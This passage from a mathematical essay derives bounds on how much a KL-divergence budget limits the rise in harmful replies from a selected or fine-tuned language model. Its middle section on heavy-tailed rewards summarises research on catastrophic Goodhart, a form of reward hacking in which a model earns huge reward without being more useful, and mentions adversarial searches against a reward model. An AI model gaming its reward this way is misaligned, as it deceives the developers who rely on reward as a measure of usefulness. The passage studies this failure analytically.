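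When a rule is tested on m examples unrelated to it, the chance that its error rate on them differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.1, this bound is less than one in 10⁸⁶. If the rules an algorithm produces carry 10 bits of information about their training sample, the bound for that sample is 5.5 percent. Doubling the number of examples roughly squares the first bound but only halves the second, to 2.8 percent.

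Bassily and colleagues construct an algorithm that is this unreliable. In their example the correct label is always 1. The algorithm has a fixed list of roughly 2^m/m sets, each covering at most half of the possible inputs. If all m training examples lie in one of these sets, the algorithm learns the rule "1 inside the set, 0 outside", which is right on every training example but wrong on at least half of new inputs. Otherwise it learns the correct rule.

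The bad case has a probability between 1/m and 4/m. Specifying one set from such a long list takes about m bits, but the algorithm does this in only a few of every m runs, so the average number of bits its rules carry stays constant as m grows. Its failure rate falls only in proportion to 1/m, while the corresponding probability for an unrelated sample falls exponentially.

### The slow growth of y ln y

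KL divergence belongs to a large family called the f-divergences. Each is defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and equals the average of f(Q(x)/P(x)) over replies x drawn from the base distribution P. Choosing f(y) = y · ln y gives KL(Q‖P), because the factor y converts an average under P into an average under Q. Other choices of f lead to different results, so the family helps to explain why the permitted harm depends on the logarithm of the base rate.

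Suppose a selector multiplies the probability of every harmful reply by y, so that q = p · y. Harmful replies contribute p · f(y) to the divergence. If q is small, the harmless replies keep ratios close to 1 and contribute almost nothing. The selector uses up its budget when p · f(y) = D, so the permitted harm is about

p · f⁻¹(D/p),

where f⁻¹ is the inverse of f for ratios above 1. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, prove that this is correct in the limit of ever rarer events, provided that f(y)/y grows without limit. Their proof assumes that f is flat at y = 1, which for KL divergence means using y · ln y − y + 1 instead of y · ln y. The two functions give the same divergence, because the likelihood ratio always averages 1 under the base. In the running example, the first gives a permitted harm of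 9.6 percent, compared with the exact 9.5.

Since q = p · y, the equation p · f(y) = D becomes q · f(y)/y = D. The ratio f(y)/y is therefore the divergence used per unit of harmful probability. If f(y) grows only in proportion to y, this ratio is bounded, and the permitted harm stays above some fixed level however rare the event is under the base. Birghila and colleagues prove this for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

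For KL divergence, each unit of probability placed on the harmful event uses roughly ln y of the budget, where y is the ratio of the event's probability to its base rate p. Since ln y grows without limit, the permitted harm goes to zero as p does, but slowly, because ln y grows very slowly. The logarithm in the bound arises because f(y) = y · ln y exceeds y only by the factor ln y. If f grew like y², the divergence per unit of probability would rise in proportion to y, and the permitted harm would fall with the square root of p.

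Birghila and colleagues studied the risk of very large losses, so they state their results in terms of loss size. If the base probability p of a loss above x falls as x^(−β), the highest probability within a KL budget of D falls only as D/(β · ln x). Since β · ln x equals ln(1/p), this is D/ln(1/p), the same expression the exact bound approaches.

### When rarer harms are also worse

Treating harm as a yes/no event ignores its size, and the rarest harms are often the largest. Suppose the base assistant can give three kinds of harmful reply, each a thousand times rarer than the one before but harming a thousand times as many people. Under the base, each kind then has the same expected number of victims, one per million replies. The table shows what happens if a selector uses its entire budget of 1 nat on one kind.

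| People harmed by one reply | Base rate | Permitted rate | Expected victims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 43,000 |

A smaller budget reduces the expected harm from any given kind of reply, but a rarer and more harmful kind can raise it again. With a budget of a thousandth of a nat, the last kind of reply would cause about 59 expected victims instead of 43,000. Under the same budget, a reply that harms a billion people and has a base rate of one in 10¹⁵ would again cause about 43,000.

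Under a KL budget of D, a harm of size s with base rate p can add about D · s/ln(1/p) to the expected damage. If s grows no faster than ln(1/p) as harms get rarer, the expected damage is at most proportional to the budget. If s grows faster and there is no largest possible harm, any budget above zero permits unlimited expected damage. In practice, the number of people in the world limits the size of a harm, but the budget then adds little protection beyond that limit.

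The size of a loss often grows faster than ln(1/p) as its base rate p falls. Birghila and colleagues estimate β at 2.03 from 2,167 large fire-insurance claims in Denmark between 1980 and 1990. With that value, a loss a thousand times larger is about a million times rarer. Under a budget of 1 nat, lowering the base rate from one in a million to one in a trillion reduces the permitted probability by a little more than half, while the loss becomes a thousand times larger.

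Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, had found this problem in forecasts of extreme events, such as the wind speed a skyscraper will face once in a thousand years. These forecasts usually extrapolate from past records. Blanchet and Murthy wanted a cautious version that allows for error in the fitted distribution, and they first considered the worst distribution within a KL budget.

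The worst distribution for one size of event is not the worst for another, but Blanchet and Murthy prove that a single distribution can come close to the worst case at every large size. For any budget, however small, some distribution Q within it gives events of at least any sufficiently large size a probability of at least c/ln²(1/p), where p is their base probability and c is a positive constant. The logarithm is squared because the selector has to divide its budget among all sizes. The divergence is roughly the average of ln(1/p) under Q, which is finite if the probabilities fall as 1/ln²(1/p) but infinite if they fall as 1/ln(1/p).

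If the base distribution's probabilities fall exponentially with size x, ln(1/p) is proportional to x, and the bad distribution's probabilities fall only as 1/x², so its average is finite but its variance is infinite. If the base follows a power law, as the Danish claims nearly do, the bad distribution's probabilities fall as 1/ln² x and even its average is infinite. A reinsurer who used the worst case to decide how much capital to hold could get an infinite answer. Blanchet and Murthy call such analyses "neither useful nor interesting" and recommend other divergences for this purpose.

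### Heavy-tailed rewards

The same mathematics applies to the reward used in reinforcement learning. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as the sum of a reply's true usefulness and an error. They find that whether a KL penalty protects a language model from these errors depends on how often the base model produces replies with very large ones.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number a, the probability p of a value above x eventually becomes far larger than e^(−ax) as x increases. Taking logarithms shows that x then grows faster than ln(1/p), which is the same dividing line as for damage. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

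Their main theorem is that if rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then some distribution has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. The proof uses the two-factor distribution from the previous section. For a threshold t and a constant c, this distribution raises the total probability of rewards above t from p to c/t, without changing their relative probabilities. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/p), which goes to zero as the threshold rises, because t grows faster than ln(1/p).

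Suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x², and the aim is to raise the average reward by at least 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the selector raises a base probability of one in a million to 1 percent, and the divergence is 0.082 nats. With a threshold of a million, it raises a base probability of one in a trillion to one in 100,000, and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. With a threshold of a billion, the divergence is 0.0000002 nats, and almost every reply from the resulting model would look like one from the base model.

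Kwa and colleagues prove that a language model can behave this way when it writes one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. They apply the two factors to whole texts, then work out the token probabilities that would produce those texts. They also prove that a light-tailed quantity cannot change much when the divergence is small. If true usefulness is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a model can therefore get an enormous reward while being no more useful than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

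The assumption that usefulness is light-tailed excludes replies disastrous enough to dominate the average, so catastrophic Goodhart then wastes training rather than causing harm. If damage is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, the theorem applies to damage directly, and an arbitrarily small KL budget permits arbitrarily large expected damage.

The theorem proves only that such models exist, and training might not produce them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that training with a fixed penalty would increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still produce a useful model. They are more pessimistic about a strict cap on the divergence. Once the average reward is large, they argue, a model under a cap gains most by making its few wrongly rewarded replies more extreme, and it loses little reward if all its other replies get worse. This argument comes from a simplified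 model, not a proof. Developers would also have some chance to notice the problem, since replies with extreme rewards usually have to appear during training before training can make them more likely, and those rewards would stand out in the records.

Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, weakening the KL penalty raises usefulness without limit. But they acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. Earlier experiments had found that training too hard against a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings, makes replies worse. They think this probably happens because the replies with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

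To find out whether rewards in real systems are light-tailed or heavy-tailed, they examined two open reward models of the time, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the written texts were close to a normal distribution, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

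A sample of 16,000 texts contains little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000, and the theorem depends on far rarer ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly, using an optimization method developed for attacks on language models. The best sequence they found scored only 2.24, and its probability under the chat model was about e^(−1340). A model that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and an average reward less than 0.03 higher. Keeping only the best 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's replies would give the same divergence and raise the reward far more. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could not rule out higher scores.

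These results describe two small reward models that imitate human ratings. Kwa and colleagues expected that heavy tails might appear when rewards come from events in the world. Their example is an AI system that trades shares and receives its profit as reward, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Developers can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by confining rewards between a fixed minimum and maximum. But once a trading system's losses reached the minimum reward, it would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one. Confining rewards also doesn't change the permitted harm, which depends only on the base harm rate and the budget.

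## Pinsker's inequality: a simple bound for small budgets

Pinsker's inequality is the best-known bound on how far a KL budget lets a probability move, and it is simple enough to use in one's head. For a budget of D nats,

Q(E) ≤ p + √(D/2).

With a budget of 0.02 nats, for example, no selector can raise the probability of any event by more than 10 percentage points. Mark Pinsker first proved a version with a worse constant. Solomon Kullback, Imre Csiszár and Johannes Kemperman independently proved the version above.

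The bound is close to exact when the budget is small and the event has probability near 1/2 under the base. For rare harms, it is far too high because of one step in the proof.

### The proof

Hold p fixed and consider how kl(u‖p) changes as u rises from p to q. As in the derivation of the exact bound, its slope is zero at u = p. The slope itself rises at the rate

1/u + 1/(1 − u) = 1/( u(1 − u) ).

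The product u(1 − u) is at most 1/4, which it reaches at u = 1/2, so this rate is never below 4. By the time we reach u, the slope is therefore at least 4(u − p). Integrating the slope from p to q gives

kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)².

If the binary KL is at most D, then q − p is at most √(D/2). The data-processing inequality extends this from yes/no distributions to all distributions.

The result holds for every event, including the one whose probability rises most, so the total variation distance between P and Q is also at most √(D/2). Lee and colleagues give the full proof, starting from that event. Total variation distance is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound when the limit is on KL(P‖Q).

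### Where the bound is nearly exact

The proof loses nothing at u = 1/2 and very little nearby. Suppose an assistant recommends each of two products half the time, and a selector raises the chance of the first to 1/2 + ε. Expanding the logarithms gives

kl(1/2 + ε ‖ 1/2) = 2ε² + (4/3)ε⁴ + …

For ε = 0.1, the budget is 0.02014 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the first product to at most 60.03 percent of recommendations, compared with a true maximum of 60 percent. The gap widens as the budget grows. At 0.5 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 100 percent, while the exact bound is 95.2 percent.

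The two bounds differ for every budget D above zero, since u equals 1/2 at only one point between p and q. They agree in the limit as D goes to zero, so no constant above 2 could replace the 2 in 2(q − p)² for every p.

### What goes wrong for rare harms

The rate 1/(u(1 − u)) grows without limit as u approaches 0. When u is one in a million, the rate is about a million, but the proof replaces it with 4 and so loses the information that the harm is rare.

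Suppose a selector raises the chance of harm from one in a million to 1 percent. Values of u between one in a million and one in 100,000 contribute 0.023 nats to the binary KL. After the replacement, they contribute less than a millionth of a nat. The full divergence is 0.082 nats, but Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.0002 nats.

As a result, the permitted increase no longer depends on the base rate. With a budget of 1 nat, Pinsker's inequality allows harm in about 71 percent of replies whether the base rate is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The exact limits are 22.1 and 4.3 percent, respectively. At 2 nats or more, the inequality gives no limit, although the exact limit at 2 nats is 17.9 percent for a base rate of one in a million.

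Reducing the budget does not help much, because the square root of the budget falls more slowly than the budget itself. At a thousandth of a nat, Pinsker's inequality allows harm in 2.2 percent of replies and the exact bound allows 0.023 percent, so the overestimate grows from about sevenfold to a hundredfold. To guarantee that the probability of harm no more than doubles from one in a million, the inequality requires a budget no larger than two trillionths of a nat, while the exact bound allows about 0.4 millionths.

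Pinsker's inequality weakens bounds in statistics in the same way. Seldin explains that applying it to the binary KL turns the bound e^(−n · kl(q‖p)) on sampling errors into Hoeffding's inequality, e^(−2n(q − p)²). For ten harmful replies in a thousand at a base rate of one in a million, the first bound gave a probability of at most 2 in 10³⁶, while Hoeffding's inequality gives at most 82 percent.

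A better constant would not fix this. Reid and Williamson's *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* gives an explicit, tight bound on the total variation distance for a given KL divergence. At 1 nat, the largest possible distance is about 0.66, not much below Pinsker's 0.71. A selector achieves it by raising an event's probability from a base rate of about 25 percent to about 92 percent. Any bound that doesn't depend on p has to allow for such events, so a useful bound on rare harm has to take p into account.

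### A bound proportional to the budget

One repair changes only the step that caused the trouble. For u between p and q, the rate 1/(u(1 − u)) is at least 1/u, which is at least 1/q. Using 1/q in place of 4 gives

kl(q‖p) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q).

Setting the right-hand side to at most D and solving the quadratic gives

Q(E) ≤ p + D + √(D² + 2pD).

Seldin presents a slightly stronger form, which also keeps the contribution of 1/(1 − u), as the refined Pinsker's inequality.

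If p is much smaller than D, the new bound is about 2D. Dividing a small budget by 100 therefore divides the bound by about 100, whereas Pinsker's bound grows with the square root of the budget. But the new bound is tighter than Pinsker's only when D is below an eighth of a nat, and it gives no limit once D reaches half a nat. It also stays near 2D however small p becomes.

The linear bound works best when the budget is smaller than the base rate. Suppose 1 percent of an assistant's replies contain careless medical advice, and the budget is 0.001 nats. The exact upper limit on the new rate is 1.48 percent. The linear bound gives 1.56 percent, and Pinsker's inequality gives 3.24 percent.

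This accuracy has a general explanation. According to Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, divergences of this family behave like the chi-squared divergence when the two distributions are sufficiently close. For a yes/no event, the KL divergence is then approximately

(q − p)²/( 2p(1 − p) ).

For small p this is nearly the same as (q − p)²/(2q), because q and p are almost equal.

### The best factor for a given base rate

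The other repair keeps the squared difference but replaces the factor 2 with the largest one that is valid for the base rate in question. Ordentlich and Weinberger (2005), in *A distribution dependent refinement of Pinsker's inequality*, found the best factor that depends only on the base distribution. For a yes/no event it is

c(p) = ln( (1 − p)/p ) / (1 − 2p),

and the resulting limit is

Q(E) ≤ p + √( D/c(p) ).

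As the base rate p approaches one half, c(p) approaches 2, which gives Pinsker's inequality. At a base rate of one in a million, c(p) is 13.8.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof that divides kl(q‖p) by (q − p)² and holds p fixed. This ratio is a weighted average of 1/(2u(1 − u)) over u between p and q, with more weight near p. The ratio is convex in q, so it has a single minimum. Since u(1 − u) is symmetric about one half, the minimum is at q = 1 − p, where the interval from p to q is centred on one half. There the binary KL is (1 − 2p) · ln((1 − p)/p), and dividing by (1 − 2p)² gives c(p).

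The bound is therefore exact at q = 1 − p, and no larger factor could hold for every q. In the running example, q = 1 − p corresponds to a budget of 13.8 nats and a selector that is harmful in all but one reply in a million. Developers care about much smaller values of q, where the true ratio is well above c(p), so the bound is too high.

Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul had published a closely related inequality in 1998, which leads to the same bound by way of robust optimization. The formula from Hu and Hong's method contains the term ln(1 + p(e^t − 1)). Kearns and Saul's inequality limits this term to at most pt + t²/(4c(p)), so

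Q(E) ≤ p + D/t + t/( 4c(p) ).

The best choice of t is 2√(c(p) · D), and substituting it gives p + √(D/c(p)) again.

For quick calculations, Gerchinovitz and colleagues replace c(p) with the larger of 2 and ln(1/p), which never exceeds c(p). This gives Pinsker's inequality for base rates above about 13.5 percent, and below that the factor is ln(1/p). They describe the result as an interpolation between Pinsker's and Fano's inequalities, which saves statisticians from having to choose between the two.

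The improvement depends on applying the bound to the harm event itself. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* explains that the refinement matters most when the "balance coefficient" of the base distribution is small.

For a yes/no distribution, the coefficient in this 2012 monograph is the smaller of p and 1 − p. A language model spreads its probability over a great many replies, so some set of them has a base probability very close to one half. If no single reply has a probability above 1 percent, the factor for the total variation distance is at most 2.0001, so a developer who first bounds that distance and then applies the bound to the harm event gains practically nothing.

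### Comparison with the exact bound

The table gives the limits for a base harm rate of one in a million.

| KL budget (nats) | Exact bound | Pinsker | Linear bound | Best-factor bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.023% | 2.2% | 0.20% | 0.85% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 22.4% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 70.7% | No limit | 26.9% |
| 2 | 17.9% | No limit | No limit | 38.0% |
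| 10 | 76.3% | No limit | No limit | 85.1% |

The linear bound is tighter below about 0.018 nats, and the best-factor bound is tighter above that. Neither is close to the exact limit for the budgets in the middle of the table. At 1 nat, the logarortihmic bound is 12.3 percent, much tighter than either. The best-factor bound also falls slowly as the base rate p falls, because it scales only with the square root of 1/ln(1/p). Lowering the base rate to one in a trillion reduces this bound at 1 nat from 26.9 to 19.0 percent, while the exact limit falls by more than half.

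A loose bound is still safe, but it can force developers to give up useful changes. To guarantee harm in at most 1 percent of replies, a developer who relied on Pinsker's inequality would set a budget of 0.0002 nats. The best-factor bound would allow 0.0014 nats, the linear bound 0.005 and the exact bound 0.082. A computer can find the exact bound by bisection in almost no time, so there is little reason to set a budget with any of the simpler formulas. They are more useful inside longer proofs, where a square root is easier to handle than the root of an equation.

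### A guarantee for a retrained model

Lee and colleagues retrain a reasoning model on its own filtered answers, a method they call ThinkSafe. They use Pinsker's inequality in this way to analyze how much the retraining can damage the model's answers to harmless prompts.

Their argument has two steps. First, if the safety filter accepts a fraction α of the original model's answers to a harmless prompt, the total variation distance between the original model and the training target, which contains only the accepted answers, is exactly 1 − α. Second, the retrained model will not match the target perfectly, but if KL(target ‖ retrained model) = δ, the total variation distance between them is at most √(δ/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

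Adding the distances gives a limit for any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct. The average score on a prompt can change by at most

1 − α + √(δ/2).

The same formula holds for the average over many prompts, with the averages of α and δ in place of the individual values.

The filtering term is usually small. For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the filter rejected 0.74 percent of the answers to harmless prompts, although for the smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model it rejected 11 percent. The Pinsker term is harder to keep small. It exceeds one percentage point once δ is above 0.0002 nats for an entire answer, including the reasoning, and it reaches 7.1 points at 0.01 nats.

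Lee and colleagues use a tighter bound, 1 − e^(−δ), on the chance that the retrained model gives an answer the filter would reject. It follows from the restriction rule with the retrained model as the base, which shows that δ is at least ln(1/a), where a is the retrained model's acceptance rate. With δ at 0.01 nats, the filter would reject at most 1 percent of answers, compared with a bound of 7.1 percent from Pinsker's inequality.

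Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove that training on a finite set of examples makes δ small, and their results suggest that it is not always small. After retraining, Qwen3-8B still gave harmful answers to 9.1 percent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, down from 35.1 percent. The filter model also judged these answers, so the rejection bound implies that the average δ on those requests is at least 0.096 nats. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and δ may be smaller on harmless ones. The direct evidence on harmless requests is reassuring, since the model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 76.1 to 78.4 percent.

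The analysis also does not prove that the model would keep its abilities on prompts from a different distribution. And the bound on rejected answers does not limit harmful answers that the filter mistakenly accepts.

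## The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality: a bound for large budgets

Pinsker's inequality gives no limit on harm once the budget reaches 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is nearly as simple and gives a limit on the total variation distance at every finite budget. If KL(Q‖P) is at most D nats, the distance between P and Q is at most

√(1 − e^(−D)).

This bound is always less than 1, so the two distributions must overlap to some extent. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out that Pinsker's inequality allows two distributions with a divergence of 2.01 nats to have almost no overlap.

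Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber (1978) introduced the inequality in *Estimation des densités*, a paper on how accurately a statistician can estimate an unknown probability density from a sample. They wanted to prove that no method could exceed a certain accuracy. If two different densities produce overlapping distributions of samples, a sample from the overlap could have come from either, and any estimate based on it must be wrong for at least one of them. A lower limit on the overlap therefore gives a lower limit on the error.

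### The inequality in terms of harm

For a harm event with base rate p, the distance gives the limit Q(E) ≤ p + √(1 − e^(−D)). Textbooks often state a second form, which holds for any event E:

P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ ½ · e^(−D).

This inequality follows from the first because its left-hand side is 1 − (Q(E) − P(E)), which is at least 1 minus the total variation distance, and 1 − √(1 − y) is at least y/2 for any y between 0 and 1. Statisticians read P(E) as the probability of a false alarm and Q(not E) as the probability of a miss for a test that attributes an output to Q whenever it falls in E. The inequality means that no test can make both probabilities very small.

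In the harm problem, Q(not E) is the chance that a selected reply is harmless. Writing q for Q(E) and rearranging,

q ≤ 1 + p − ½ · e^(−D).

So if p is less than half of e^(−D), some replies must remain harmless. At 10 nats, this requires a base harm rate below about one in 44,000. The exact condition is p < e^(−D), or below about one in 22,000 at 10 nats, so the simple form is too strict by only a factor of two. In the running example, where p is one in a million, the simple form guarantees some harmless replies up to a budget of 13.1 nats, while the exact limit is 13.8.

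The second form is never tighter than the first, and it is much looser for small budgets, since it still allows a total variation distance of one half as D goes to zero. Canonne notes that Alexandre Tsybakov's statistics textbook gives only this weaker form, and sees no clear reason to prefer it, although it makes some proofs slightly simpler.

### The proof in two steps

The proof compares both the divergence and the total variation distance with a third quantity,

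Σ √( P(x) · Q(x) ), summed over all replies x.

This sum measures overlap. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no replies in common.

The first step bounds the sum from below. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) turns it into an average, over replies drawn from Q, of √(P(x)/Q(x)). That square root is e raised to the power of minus half the log likelihood ratio. The exponential function is convex, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The average log likelihood ratio under Q is the KL divergence, so

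Σ √( P(x) · Q(x) ) ≥ e^(−KL(Q‖P)/2) ≥ e^(−D/2).

The second step bounds the same sum from above. For each reply, let m(x) be the smaller of P(x) and Q(x), and let M(x) be the larger. Together they add up to 2 over all replies, and their differences add up to twice the total variation distance, TV. The smaller values therefore add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV. Since m(x) · M(x) equals P(x) · Q(x), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

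( Σ √( P(x) · Q(x) ) )² ≤ Σ m(x) · Σ M(x) = (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV².

Combining the two steps gives e^(−D) ≤ 1 − TV², which rearranges to the inequality.

The example of the assistant with three possible replies shows how much each step loosens the bound. The divergence is 0.173 nats, so e^(−D) is 0.841. The square of the sum is 0.916, and 1 − TV² is 0.938. Jensen's inequality accounts for most of the gap between e^(−D) and 1 − TV². The resulting upper bound on the distance is 0.40, while Pinsker's inequality gives 0.29 and the true distance is 0.25.

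The proof in the 1979 version of Bretagnolle and Huber's paper takes only a line. It splits the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) into two parts, one for replies that selection makes more likely and one for those it makes less likely, and applies Jensen's inequality to each. Writing π for the overlap, 1 − TV, they obtain

e^(−D) ≤ π(2 − π) < 2π.

The middle expression equals 1 − TV², so this one line contains both forms of the inequality.

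### Why no selector reaches the bound

A selector could reach the bound only if neither step of the proof lost anything.

Jensen's inequality is an equality only when the averaged quantity is constant. Here, this requires the likelihood ratio to be the same for every reply that Q can give, so Q must be the base distribution restricted to some set A and rescaled. If the divergence is D, A must have base probability e^(−D).

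The Cauchy–Schwarz step is an equality only when the ratio of the smaller probability to the larger one is the same for every reply. For the restricted distribution, this ratio is e^(−D) for replies inside A and zero for replies outside A, because their selected probability is zero. The step is therefore an equality only if there are no replies outside A, in which case D is zero.

Some pairs pass the second test. Suppose an assistant has two replies with probabilities of 10 and 90 percent, and a selector swaps them. For each reply, the smaller of its two probabilities is a ninth of the larger. But the likelihood ratio is 9 for one reply and 1/9 for the other, so Jensen's inequality is not exact. The divergence is 1.76 nats, the bound on the distance is 0.91, and the true distance is 0.80.

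### Keeping only the top fraction

The restricted distribution still comes close to the bound. By the restriction rule, it uses exactly D nats. It gives A a probability of 1 and the base gives A a probability of e^(−D), so the total variation distance is 1 − e^(−D) and the overlap is e^(−D). The inequality guarantees an overlap of at least 1 − √(1 − e^(−D)). The actual overlap is larger than this by a factor of 1 + √(1 − e^(−D)), which is always less than 2.

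This selector ranks the base model's replies by some score and keeps the top fraction e^(−D). At D = 3 nats it keeps the top-scoring 5 percent, and at 10 nats the top one in 22,000. If harmful replies score highest and make up exactly e^(−D) of the base model's output, every reply the selector keeps is harmful.

The budget therefore does not limit the probability of a harm whose probability under the base is at least e^(−D). With 10 nats, any bound that ignores the base rate must allow an event's probability to rise by at least 99.995 percentage points.

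For large budgets, keeping the top fraction is practically the best way to move two distributions apart. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, derived the same tight bound as Reid and Williamson, the largest possible total variation distance for a given KL divergence. By data processing, yes/no distributions are enough, so the problem is to maximize q − p subject to kl(q‖p) ≤ D. Duality reduces this to the smallest value, over all positive numbers η, of

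1/(e^η − 1) + ( ln(e^η − 1) − ln η − 1 + D ) / η.

Koolen found no simpler expression, but a computer can evaluate this one easily. For large D, the best η is close to e^D, which gives almost exactly 1 − e^(−D), the distance that the top-fraction selector reaches. At 1 nat, the maximum is 0.664 and this selector reaches 0.632. At 2 nats, the figures are 0.8652 and 0.8647. Nearly all of the factor of two at large budgets therefore comes from looseness in the inequality, and a better selector could not remove it.

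### Improving the constant

Gerchinovitz and colleagues recover part of this slack by replacing ½ in the second form with e^(−1/e), or about 0.69:

P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ 0.69 · e^(−D).

Their proof works directly with the binary KL. Writing r for 1 − q, the harmless replies contribute r · ln(r/(1 − p)) to it. This is never below −1/e, for the same reason that a · ln a is never below −1/e. Therefore

−kl(q‖p) ≤ q · ( ln(p/q) + 1/e ) + (1 − q) · (1/e).

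The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers, with weights q and 1 − q. Because the exponential function is convex, e raised to this average is at most the average of the two exponentials, which gives

e^(−kl(q‖p)) ≤ e^(1/e) · ( p + 1 − q ).

Dividing by e^(1/e) gives the result for yes/no distributions, and the data processing inequality extends it to all other distributions. The probability of harm, q, is therefore at most 1 + p − 0.69 · e^(−D).

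The improved form is always tighter than the version with ½. Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe it as neither better nor worse than the square-root form. The square-root form is tighter for budgets below about 0.22 nats, and the improved form is tighter above that. Evaluating Koolen's expression numerically shows that the constant could be raised to just under 0.84 and the bound would still hold for every budget.

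An older bound by Igor Vajda, from 1970, is tighter than the square-root form at every budget:

D ≥ ln( (1 + TV)/(1 − TV) ) − 2 · TV/(1 + TV).

Solving Vajda's bound for the distance requires the Lambert W function, so Sason prefers the square-root form for further analysis. Sason calls the difference between the two bounds marginal for large divergences. At 4 nats, the square-root form limits the distance to 0.991 and Vajda's bound limits it to 0.987. The difference matters more when measuring the remaining overlap. The square-root form guarantees an overlap of at least 0.92 percent, the improved constant 1.27 percent and Vajda's bound 1.35 percent, while the smallest possible overlap is 1.83 percent.

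### The three bounds compared

The table gives the limits on harm for a base rate of one in a million. The last column uses the improved constant.

| KL budget (nats) | Exact bound | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber, square-root form | Bretagnolle–Huber, improved constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.1% | 10.0% | 31.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 22.4% | 30.8% | 37.4% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 70.7% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
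| 3 | 25.9% | No limit | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 76.3% | No limit | 99.998% | 99.997% |

Pinsker's inequality is tighter than the square-root form up to a budget of about 1.59 nats, and looser above that. It is tighter by at most a factor of √2, because 1 − e^(−D) is at most D, so the square-root form is at most √D, which is √2 times Pinsker's √(D/2). The bound with the improved constant becomes tighter than Pinsker's inequality at a slightly smaller budget, about 1.34 nats.

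The exact bound is far below both at every budget in the table. At 10 nats, the square-root form guarantees only that about one reply in 46,000 is harmless, while the exact bound guarantees that nearly one in four is. The logarithmic bound is also simple, and it limits the probability of harm to 26.7 percent at 3 nats and 77.4 percent at 10. A developer who knows the base harm rate therefore has no reason to use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to set a limit on a rare harm.

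### Where the simple bounds are still useful

Gerchinovitz and colleagues acknowledge that inverting the binary KL gives the best general bound, but call the result "unreadable". A simple formula is easier to use inside a longer proof. Such a proof may not specify which event matters, in which case it can use a limit on the total variation distance, a single number that covers every event at once.

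Canonne gives an example from hypothesis testing in which the choice between the two simple bounds is important. Suppose a selector makes an assistant recommend the first of two products 55 percent of the time instead of 50. An auditor sees n independent recommendations and wants to know which version produced them, with a chance of error of at most δ in either case. Some event must then have a probability of at least 1 − δ under one version and at most δ under the other, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of n recommendations must be at least 1 − 2δ. Each recommendation adds about 0.005 nats to the divergence. This gives a minimum number of recommendations:

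| Chance of error, δ | Minimum from Pinsker | Minimum from Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 255 | 204 |
| One in a million | 398 | 2,474 |

If the auditor can tolerate a 10 percent chance of error, the divergence is small and Pinsker's inequality gives the higher minimum number of recommendations. But the minimum from Pinsker's inequality never exceeds 398, however small δ is, because at 398 recommendations the divergence reaches 2 nats and the bound becomes trivial. The Bretagnolle–Huber minimum grows with ln(1/δ), which is the correct rate.

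Some researchers use whichever of the two bounds is smaller. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, face this choice when they bound how much worse a learned rule does on new data than on its training data. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), which proposes a way to handle delays in reinforcement learning from human feedback, combines Pinsker's inequality with the ½ form and switches between them at 1.626 nats. In simulations at three levels of divergence, the combined bound always held, but at small divergences it was about ten times too high. Using 0.69 instead of ½ would lower the combined bound at every divergence above 1.34 nats, with no drawback.

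The simple bounds also help when the base rate is unknown. A developer may discover a new kind of harmful reply only after releasing the assistant, and may have no estimate of how often the base system would have given it. With a budget of 1 nat, Pinsker's inequality still implies that selection raised the probability of such a reply by at most 71 percentage points.

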